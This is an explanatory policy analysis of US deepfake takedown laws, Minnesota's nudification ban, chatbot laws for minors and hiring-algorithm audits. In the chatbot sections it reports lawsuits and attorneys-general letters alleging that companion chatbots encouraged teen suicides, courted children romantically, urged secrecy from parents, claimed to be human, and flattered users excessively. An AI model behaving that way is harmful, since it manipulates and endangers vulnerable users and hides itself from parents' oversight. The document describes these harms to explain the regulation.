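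The act's removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section treats those separately from digital forgeries. A court could therefore conclude that platforms need not remove digital forgeries. The opposing argument, which the Congressional Research Service also sets out, seems stronger. The act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the broader term should include it.

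The Take It Down Act also does not say how its removal duty fits with Section 230, which protects platforms from most claims about users' posts but not from copyright claims. A platform could therefore argue that Section 230 still protects it from FTC enforcement, and the agency would have to persuade a court that Congress had implicitly narrowed the older law.

### What Congress copied and what it left out

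| Part of the model | DMCA, section 512 (1998) | Take It Down Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Online services that want protection from copyright claims | Public sites and apps that mainly host users' posts or regularly publish such images |
| Trigger | A copyright owner's notice, or the service's own knowledge | A request from the person shown or her representative |
| What to do | Remove; handle counter-notices; terminate repeat infringers | Remove; look for known identical copies |
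| By when | "Expeditiously" | Within 48 hours |
| Who enforces | Copyright owners, in court | FTC |
| Penalty | Loss of immunity | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |

The drafters almost certainly worked from section 512, because the two laws share distinctive wording. Both require a "physical or electronic signature" and information "reasonably sufficient" to locate the material. The closest match is the clause that protects platforms from lawsuits over removals. Both versions cover the "good faith disabling of access to, or removal of" material, even if it later turns out to be lawful, and both refer to facts or circumstances that make the violation "apparent".

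The 2025 act also appears to contain a copying error. The DMCA protects a service that removes material because of a complaint *or* because of apparent facts, but the 2025 act leaves out the "or". Read literally, it protects a platform only when the violation is apparent, which is strange for a law meant to make platforms act quickly on complaints. The omission is hard to explain unless the drafters were adapting an existing sentence.

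Under the DMCA, a host is protected from liability for removing material only if it tells the subscriber about the removal and responds to any counter-notice. The Take It Down Act of 2025 keeps the protection but has no counter-notice process and does not require platforms to tell the person who posted the picture. It also omits the DMCA's requirement of a statement under penalty of perjury and its right to sue over knowingly false notices, although such suits had achieved little in copyright. When platforms wrote their own trademark policies, they likewise adopted the complaint form more readily than the right of reply.

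Congress had good reason to drop the counter-notice, because a deepfake victim who received one would have to sue to keep the picture down, possibly under her own name. But that does not explain why Congress left out any penalty for knowingly false requests. It could also have borrowed the safeguards against abusive notices in Europe's Digital Services Act.

### Fifty fake images on X

Before the act, a victim could ask a platform to apply its own rules on nudity or, if she owned the copyright, send a DMCA notice. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two routes on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces matched no real person. They then posted each picture once from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts.

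The researchers reported 25 posts on X as copyright infringement and another 25 as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 copyright posts within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. After three weeks, it had removed none of the posts reported as nudity and had not penalized the accounts behind them.

The comparison has some flaws. The copyright notices were longer, because a short one had failed in a pretest, and X's nudity form asks for an official ID. X also removed all the copies of a given picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals probably reflect about five decisions. Hardly anyone saw the posts, and X might respond faster to a picture that spreads widely. These flaws seem unlikely to explain a difference of 25 removals to zero, but the result comes from only one company.

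The audit took place in 2024, before the criminal offenses or the removal duty existed. X already had a form and a published policy for both kinds of complaint. The main difference was that X could lose its safe harbor for ignoring a copyright notice but faced no legal penalty for ignoring a nudity report. Copying the DMCA's procedure without its legal force would therefore have achieved little, and Qiwei and colleagues called for a dedicated law.

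X removed the pictures even though the researchers probably owned no copyright in them, since American law requires a human author. A platform under legal pressure may care little whether a complaint is valid. This helps victims who did not take the photograph, but it would help dishonest complainants just as much.

The new duty suits victims better than copyright. The victim of a deepfake usually owns no copyright in it, and X passes a copyright complainant's name and address to the accused user, who may be her abuser. In another pretest, reporting one copy of a picture left the duplicates online, even when the same account had posted them. The 2025 act requires platforms to deal with duplicates, but only identical copies that they know about. According to the National Law Review, the FTC has suggested hashing, which gives a picture a digital fingerprint so that software can recognize it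 again. Qiwei and colleagues point out that people can evade hash matching by editing the picture.

The audit is weaker evidence that the new duty will work as well as the DMCA did on X, because copyright owners can sue on their own and claim large statutory damages, while a victim has to wait for the FTC to act. But the FTC's penalties do not depend on whether a platform is liable for what its users do, so the Supreme Court's ruling in Cox does not weaken them.

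### Three forums after the vote

The House passed the bill on April 28, 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied whether the two events together reduced the sharing of such images on 4chan and two large pornographic forums, which they call Websites A and B to avoid sending them visitors.

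They used a synthetic control, which builds a comparison from things the events should not have affected. Let Y(t) be the number of posts in a deepfake section in week t, and Yⱼ(t) the number in another pornographic section j of the same site. The method picks non-negative weights wⱼ that add up to 1, so that the weighted sum Σ wⱼYⱼ(t) follows Y(t) as closely as possible before the events. The estimated effect in each week after the events is Y(t) − Σ wⱼYⱼ(t).

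The researchers tested whether a gap could be due to chance by repeating the calculation for each comparison section, as if the events had affected that section instead. If the deepfake section stands out more than every other section, the p-value is 1 divided by the number of sections compared.

| Section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
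| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity did not fall in any of the sections most clearly devoted to deepfakes. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86 percent asked other users to make a sexual fake, often of a classmate, colleague or partner. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure of MrDeepfakes mostly moved activity elsewhere. They compare this with the 2018 American laws against online sex trafficking, after which two large advertising sites closed and offshore sites grew within months. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum.

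The study is good evidence against a large and immediate deterrent effect, but much weaker evidence that the events increased deepfake activity. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, before the House vote. A hack or some other incident took 4chan offline for much of the second half of April, so its recovery overlaps with the supposed effect. The p-value for 4chan is also above the usual 5 percent threshold. AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout 2025, which could have made AI sections grow faster than ordinary pornography sections without any new law.

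The data end on September 30, 2025, almost eight months before the removal duty applied, so the study cannot show whether that duty works. It does suggest where the duty will be hard to apply. Website A appears to operate through Belize and honors no removal requests. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request. Website B, however, generally removes material on request.

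### Lawful posts and false requests

The main objection to the removal duty is that platforms will take down lawful material. The act's wording supports this objection. Section 2 does not make it a crime to publish a picture on a matter of public concern, but the removal duty in section 3 has no such exception. A newsworthy image, or commercial pornography that a performer later disowns, could qualify for removal based on a signed request. A platform has 48 hours to decide whether the person shown consented, without hearing from the person who posted the picture, and risks a penalty if it wrongly refuses.

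The worry is reasonable given the record in copyright, where about 4 percent of the notices in one large sample targeted material that did not match the work claimed, despite the DMCA's perjury clause. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also feared the law would be used for political ends. In March 2025 President Trump told Congress he would use the law himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

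Supporters answer that the category is narrow and the harm severe. Bond (2025), a former Justice Department official, argues in the memo *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment. The Congressional Research Service notes that six state supreme courts have upheld laws against publishing intimate images. Those laws contained no comparable removal procedure, so the rulings mostly support the Act's criminal provisions.

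The need for speed is a better argument for the removal duty. Qiwei and colleagues cite research finding that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours, so even a 48-hour deadline can come too late. Waiting for the poster to respond would delay removal further.

Victims' advocates disagreed about the bill. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation endorsed it, as did Meta and Google. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims and had long campaigned for a federal criminal law, welcomed the criminal provisions but opposed the removal procedure because it expected people to misuse it. The supporters' case would be strongest if the law kept the quick removal and added a review afterwards, with the picture offline in the meantime. Congress could still add this review, which would burden victims little.

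### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints about platforms. Its chairman had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X. Soon afterwards, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. It said the companies appeared to have no procedure for removal requests, but added that this was not a formal finding. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to complain if a platform had not acted after 48 hours.

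The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) described enforcement as "in full swing" by June, although letters and guidance are much weaker measures than penalties. The Justice Department went further against publishers by seizing domains that carried forged sexual images and videos, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

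The FTC's letters to the nudify companies indicate that it thinks the law's removal duty covers fakes. But a company could answer the letter by adding a request form while its software goes on producing new pictures. Many of those pictures will circulate in private chats, where the victim may never find them.

### Minnesota's ban on the tool

Minnesota regulated the software. Its legislature voted 197 to 1 across both chambers to ban nudification technology, and the ban became law on May 7, 2026. Fortune (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the ban covers AI tools that generate a realistic "intimate part" not shown in the original image. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, more than nine times the federal maximum.

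Under the federal act, the victim has to find the picture and report it, and the platform then has to respond. Minnesota's law instead requires the toolmaker to prevent the picture from being made, so the victim does not have to do anything.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot and image generator Grok, sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. It argued that the law restricts speech based on its content and covers too much speech. The federal Justice Department supported the company.

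On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he thought a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner. In a passage quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026), he also treated the ban on tools as a direct response to harms that the state did not think it could adequately address after the fact. Gizmodo reported that he called the First Amendment questions "complex" and left them open.

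His ruling stood only until October 2, when a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

A ban on tools is harder to write than a ban on publication. A court judging a published picture can ask whether the subject consented and whether anyone was harmed. Legislators writing a ban on software must decide what to prohibit before anyone knows those answers, so the ban may also cover pictures that people make of themselves or that hurt no one. In *nudify*, Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for Grok or similar apps, considers Minnesota's ban far too broad and plainly unconstitutional. A narrower ban, limited to services used mainly to undress real people without their consent, might be more likely to survive a court challenge but could miss general image generators such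 as Grok.

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI altered Grok in Minnesota after the ban took effect and before the September ruling. This is some evidence that a tool law can change a product quickly. But xAI is only one company, and it is large, American and has a great deal to lose. An anonymous operator abroad could ignore Minnesota as easily as Website A ignores removal requests.

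### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would extend takedown rules to digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance, whether or not they are sexual. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced the bill in April 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

The bill resembles the DMCA more closely than the Take It Down Act does. It would create a new right over a person's voice and likeness and make platforms potentially liable for violating it, with a safe harbor for those that remove replicas after a notice and terminate repeat offenders' accounts. It would also penalize knowingly false notices, which the 2025 act does not. Like Minnesota's law, it would apply to some toolmakers, but only those whose products mainly serve to make unauthorized replicas.

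The bill covers much more than intimate images. A fake of a politician's voice might be a fraud, a news illustration or a joke, and the bill has exceptions for news, commentary and satire. A platform that received a notice would have to decide whether an exception applied, and would risk losing its safe harbor if it left the material up.

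## Chatbot laws for minors

Takedown laws cover material that people post on a platform, but a chatbot company's own software generates what a child reads, so removing a post after a complaint makes little sense. In 2025 and 2026 legislators responded with age checks and parental controls adapted from earlier children's laws, and with lists of things a chatbot must not do, which have no equivalent in COPPA.

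### The harms behind the laws

A companion chatbot keeps up a personal relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or confidant. Some products, such as Replika, are sold for this purpose, but people also use general assistants like ChatGPT this way. Roughly half of teenagers have used companion chatbots and 11 percent use them daily, according to figures in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

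Several families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI after teenagers died by suicide, alleging that chatbots had encouraged the suicides or discouraged the teenagers from seeking help. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about parents' reports that chatbots had pursued romantic relationships with children, told them to keep secrets from their parents, and claimed to be real people who felt abandoned. These lawsuits and reports do not show how common such conversations are. The committee also cites research in which users valued chatbots for comfort and constant availability, and often understood that they were not talking to a person.

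### The laws of 2025

New York's companion-chatbot law took effect in November 2025 and protects both adults and children. It covers AI systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. Operators must tell users they are not talking to a human, and must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

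California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the definition leaves companies uncertain about general-purpose products.

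SB 243 requires chatbot companies to have a crisis protocol for users of all ages and to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions. These extra duties do not apply to a 14-year-old who registered as a 20-year-old, because SB 243 uses the same actual knowledge test as COPPA. It does not include even the provision on willful disregard that California had added in its own privacy act.

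The three-hour reminders in New York's and California's laws probably have a common origin. New York requires a notice "at least every three hours" for "continuing AI companion interactions", and California's wording is almost the same. The interval is unusual enough to suggest copying. New York's law passed about five months earlier, but drafts of both were public in the first half of 2025, so it is less certain which state copied the other.

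From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow. Operators must measure suicidal thoughts by "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal points out that the law contains no guidance on which methods qualify. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but the law has no civil penalties.

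An earlier, stronger version of SB 243 required regular independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to a California Legislature analysis, but neither provision survived. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California withdrew their support over what they called "industry-friendly exemptions", ArcaMax reported. They preferred AB 1064, which would have barred minors from companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. A company could hardly rule out such conduct in any general chatbot, so the bill might have excluded minors from most of them. CalMatters (2025), a California news site, wrote that the choice between the bills divided the industry from child safety advocates. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

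### California replaces its own test

In his veto message, Newsom promised to build on SB 243 the following year. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a joint ballot measure, but dropped it after other advocates objected to bypassing the legislature. Legislators used the measure's framework for SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI over his death. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, eleven months after signing SB 243.

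Adam's Law deletes the duties that depended on knowing a user was a minor. Under its text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes with the earlier drafts, operators can either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by the device or app store, or apply the children's protections to everybody. Britain's design code gives companies much the same choice. Under Adam's Law, an operator that applies the protections to everybody may not change the parental default settings unless it has "actual knowledge" that the user is *not* a child. Not knowing a user's age therefore keeps the restrictions in place, the reverse of its effect under COPPA.

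The age signal comes from a separate California law of 2025, which requires whoever sets up the account to state the user's age. A parent who once helped a child lie to Facebook about their age can also enter a false age on a phone. The signal sorts users into brackets that begin at 13, 16 and 18, so 13 remains a threshold even though Adam's Law protects everyone under 18.

| Part of the model | New York (2025) | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026) |
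|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Operators of AI companions | Operators of companion chatbot platforms | Operators of companion chatbots |
| Trigger | Use by anyone | Use by anyone; extra duties for known minors | Use by under-18s, or by anyone if age is not determined |
| What to do | Disclose AI; keep a crisis protocol | Disclose AI; keep a crisis protocol; remind minors; report | Assess risks; set parental defaults; prevent listed behavior; undergo audits |
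| By when | Notice at the start and every three hours | Reminder every three hours; reports from July 2027 | Assessment before release; most duties from July 2027; audits from 2029 |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | Injured people, in court | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Liability in civil suits |

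The defaults switch off notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, though the memory rules are looser from age 16. They also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults.

The most original part is a list of 14 kinds of chatbot behavior that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. These include expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or human, discouraging children from taking breaks, encouraging them to hide their chatbot use from parents, and offering "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Unlike COPPA's rules on data, these rules apply to the conversation itself, and a parent cannot waive them.

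SB 243 was thus a first step that the legislature could quickly replace. Independent audits, which the legislature had removed from the 2025 bill, returned in 2026. Adam's Law does keep SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, adopting it by cross-reference along with its exemptions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. Putting an exemption in a definition is useful to these companies because every later law that refers to the definition also adopts the exemption.

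### The bills in Congress

The federal proposals of 2026 differ mainly in whether they exclude minors, give parents control, or make companies responsible for preventing harm.

The GUARD Act, led by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). All chatbots would have to verify users' ages and disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals (The Fulcrum, *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children*, 2026). The bill would also make it a crime for companies to "knowingly" offer minors companions that solicit or produce sexual content (summary by Senator Warner's office, 2026). The knowledge requirement is less of a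 loophole here than in COPPA, because companies would learn users' ages by verifying them.

The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, relies instead on parents, who could set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and turn off notifications and rewards. It is the closest of these bills to COPPA, but it gives parents continuing control, whereas COPPA mostly requires their consent at the start. The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced on June 23, addresses privacy, parental involvement, and children's dependence on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate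 AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

The House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in late June. Negotiators had agreed on new privacy and data broker provisions and revised the treatment of state laws to win over Democrats (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). But the House left out the duty of care that many senators consider essential (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). Blumenthal had already called the revised bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026).

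On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced its own package of four bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors. For chatbots, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use, an approach the CHATBOT Act also takes. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and news coverage had reported no committee or floor action since the August vote.

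| Proposal | Adapted from earlier children's law | New for chatbots or platforms | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Age limit; knowledge test for crimes | Ban on companions; verification for all users; criminal liability | Passed Senate committee, April 30 |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental authority; privacy settings | Control over time, rewards and notifications | Introduced in April |
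| SAFE KIDS Act | Privacy; parental involvement | Concern with emotional dependence | Introduced June 23 |
| KIDS Act | Privacy for minors | Data broker rules, without a duty of care | Passed House, June 29 |
| Senate package | Privacy; parental authority | Duty of reasonable care for platforms; family accounts for chatbots | Passed Senate committee, August 5 |

Later bills often keep the same enforcement agency too. The Kids Online Safety Act would rely on the FTC and state attorneys general, as COPPA does, while federal prosecutors would handle crimes under the GUARD Act. The duty of care departs further from COPPA than any change of agency, because a company could follow every consent rule and still be liable for a foreseeable harm. In California, a draft of Adam's Law contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, but legislators removed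 it and kept the specific requirements.

### Are these just social media rules?

In a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and argues that many copy social media measures that had already failed, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. The paper, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, recommends parental controls, clear definitions, better handling of conversations about suicide, and a "child flag" that parents can set once on a device.

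There has certainly been some transplanting from social media law to chatbot law. The GUARD Act fits her description well because it would combine age verification with a ban. Adam's Law includes time limits and advertising restrictions that would suit a social media law equally well. CalMatters reported that on the day Newsom signed it, he also signed a law requiring social media companies to either turn off features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off the platform.

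Crisis protocols and rules about romantic talk or claims of consciousness have no obvious model in social media law. Ambrose's list of mistakes includes making a scapegoat of "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. Legislators did not take the idea of regulating sycophancy from laws about users' posts. California's age signal resembles Ambrose's child flag, but she wants the flag to be optional.

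It is harder to judge whether the transplanted measures are ineffective. The evidence on COPPA supports Ambrose about age limits that depend on an honest birth date, but it is of little use for judging stronger verification. There is no comparable evidence on chatbots, because SB 243 has been in force for less than a year and its first reports are not due until July 2027. Her case is strongest against verifying everyone's age, which would burden every adult to protect a minority of users.

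Supporters take a different lesson from social media. In his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, Senator Blumenthal argues that legislators trusted social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. In the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243 and co-wrote Adam's Law with two others, hopes the new act will become a "national blueprint". Some child safety groups that backed it wanted it to be stronger. Business groups complained that its rules were prescriptive, overlapped with SB 243 and would impose costs on startups.

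The record since 2025 gives supporters of these laws a reasonable argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but a weaker argument for any particular measure. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls, but both acted after lawsuits. Character.AI's ban resembles the bans that general websites adopted because of COPPA, and it raises the same question of how many children will lie about their age to stay.

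### Which parents decide

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also objects to giving parents control, though this looks like a compromise between a ban and no rule. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), the group criticizes the bill as a one-size-fits-all mandate for how teenagers get access to AI. Ambrose, by contrast, calls the bill flawed but praises its emphasis on parents, because parental controls can reflect differences between families.

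Both are partly right. Parents can adjust the controls, so a family that wants a homework assistant with no time limit can have one, but the legal defaults still apply when parents don't adjust them. EFF was writing about the federal bill, but Adam's Law has the same problem. Under it, a 17-year-old cannot change any of the defaults if no parent has linked an account. The strictest settings therefore apply to teenagers whose parents are absent, busy or hostile, some of whom may have the most need for confidential advice.

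After civil liberties groups raised the same objection to COPPA, Congress limited the law to children under 13. The new laws extend parental authority to 18, and the stakes seem higher than an email address on a marketing list. In California, a company can connect a child in imminent danger directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent, and it should not alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm. This exception is sensible, but the company has to judge a family it knows only through the child's messages.

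### From children to everyone

Rules about a chatbot's behavior could spread to adults more easily than parental controls, which depend on a parent to set them. New York already requires disclosure and a crisis protocol for every user. Adam's Law lets a company apply its protections to all users instead of checking ages, and some companies may find it cheaper to offer one cautious product than two products. A children's law would then set the standard for adults even though no legislature had voted to extend it to them, much as American platforms brought the age limit of 13 to Europe.

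The problems also affect adults. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study in *Science* in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than human answers did. A single flattering exchange made participants less willing to repair a conflict and more certain that they had been right. The attorneys general, whose letter covered users of all ages, asked companies to test models for such outputs before release and to recall products they could not fix.

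A general duty would probably have to be narrower than the children's version. A rule that a chatbot must not deny being a machine seems reasonable at any age. A ban on simulated romance would deny adults a product that many knowingly choose, and in the United States it would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Civil liberties groups already consider the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. General laws may therefore adopt the methods of the children's laws more readily than their list of forbidden behavior. Testing before release, a documented risk assessment and an outside audit would work for many other harms. Adam's Law even accepts an assessment or audit done under another law if its scope is substantially similar, so companies have a reason to want later laws to match.

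### Testing a conversation

An official can check whether a website has a consent form by looking at it, but checking whether a chatbot flatters children too much requires a standard for excessive praise and many test conversations, because the same question can produce different answers. Testers would need long conversations as well as single questions, because safety measures can weaken gradually. California's legislators evidently saw this risk, since the rules on memory for older teenagers require controls against it.

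Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If a chatbot breaks a rule in one of every thousand conversations with children, a tester who runs 100 independent conversations has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A service with a million conversations with children a day would produce about a thousand failures daily. Each substantial update could change the failure rate.

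Few consumer protection agencies have the staff to run such tests. They would need people who can build the tests, child psychologists who can judge the results, and access to the model or the company's records. SB 243's reports go to a public health office, which understands suicide prevention but may struggle to interpret a count of referrals. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the software refers users to a hotline at the slightest mention of sadness. At the federal level, the FTC has used its power to demand information from companies for a study of companion chatbots, and two senators urged it to widen the inquiry to cover crisis tools, as Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* notes.

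Adam's Law leaves much of the oversight to auditors. Companies must describe their tests, cite the public benchmarks they consulted, and explain why if they used nothing else. The auditors must be independent and competent, and the lead auditor certifies the result under penalty of perjury, but the company chooses and pays the auditors. An earlier draft required the attorney general to write regulations and publish an annual report on the audits. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, predicted "significant" and "major" costs for those duties. Under the final act, the attorney general receives a summary from the company and can obtain the full audit report only for cause. This saves money, but an office that mostly reads companies' summaries will struggle to develop the expertise to challenge them.

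## Hiring-algorithm laws and the Colorado AI Act

Employers, lenders and landlords use software to score applicants. Some laws on this software reuse a 1970 rule about credit reports, and New York City added a yearly audit for bias. Colorado went further in 2024 with a law covering eight kinds of decision, then replaced it two years later, before it took effect.

### The notice to a rejected applicant

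The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970, regulates companies that collect information about people's debts and payments and sell it to lenders, insurers and employers. Before the act, someone could lose a loan because of a stranger's unpaid bill and never learn why. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must now send her an adverse-decision notice, which names the company that supplied the report and tells her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The company usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute. Employers must give an applicant a copy of the report before they reject her, so that she can point out errors first.

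The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which dates from 1974, also entitles a rejected borrower to the lender's principal reasons.

These rules work best against false information, because an applicant can recognize a debt that isn't hers. But she can't tell from one rejection whether a scoring program turns down women more often than men, because that comparison requires figures for everyone who applied.

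### Recorded interviews in Illinois

In 2019, Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which covers employers that use AI to analyze applicants' recorded video interviews. These employers must tell applicants beforehand that AI may analyze the recording, explain in general terms how the AI works and what characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. Applicants can also have the recording deleted.

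Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act does not define artificial intelligence and sets no penalty. An applicant may refuse to have AI analyze her video interview, but the employer doesn't have to offer her another way to apply, so she usually has to consent to be considered. Under a 2021 amendment aimed at bias, employers that rely solely on the software to choose whom to interview in person must report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state each year.

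### New York City's bias audit

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Auditing Work* (2024) describes it as the first law to require independent bias audits of hiring and promotion software. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

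The audit centers on the impact ratio, which AI Audits USA defines as a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a program screens 800 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White men | 300 | 102 | 34% | 0.85 |
| Black women | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.60 |

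Of the women, 36 percent advance, compared with 35.5 percent of the men, a ratio of 0.99. Of the white applicants, 37 percent advance, compared with 32 percent of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination. The program looks acceptable on sex and on race separately, but its ratio for Black women is 0.60. For this reason, the city's rules require auditors to calculate ratios for combined categories of sex and race.

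The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.60, although a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a discrimination suit. The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good workers, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city leaves much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Auditors may exclude some past data if they disclose the exclusion.

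### Employers who decide they are not covered

Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's narrow interpretation, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the software's score counts for 40 percent of a candidate's rating and an interview also counts for 40 percent, the employer needs no audit. The employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to report the decision.

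Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied the law from job seekers' perspective, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices the law requires them to post. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices from 13 (3.3 percent).

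The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have concluded that their tools fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The students might also have missed some postings, but ordinary applicants would probably miss them too.

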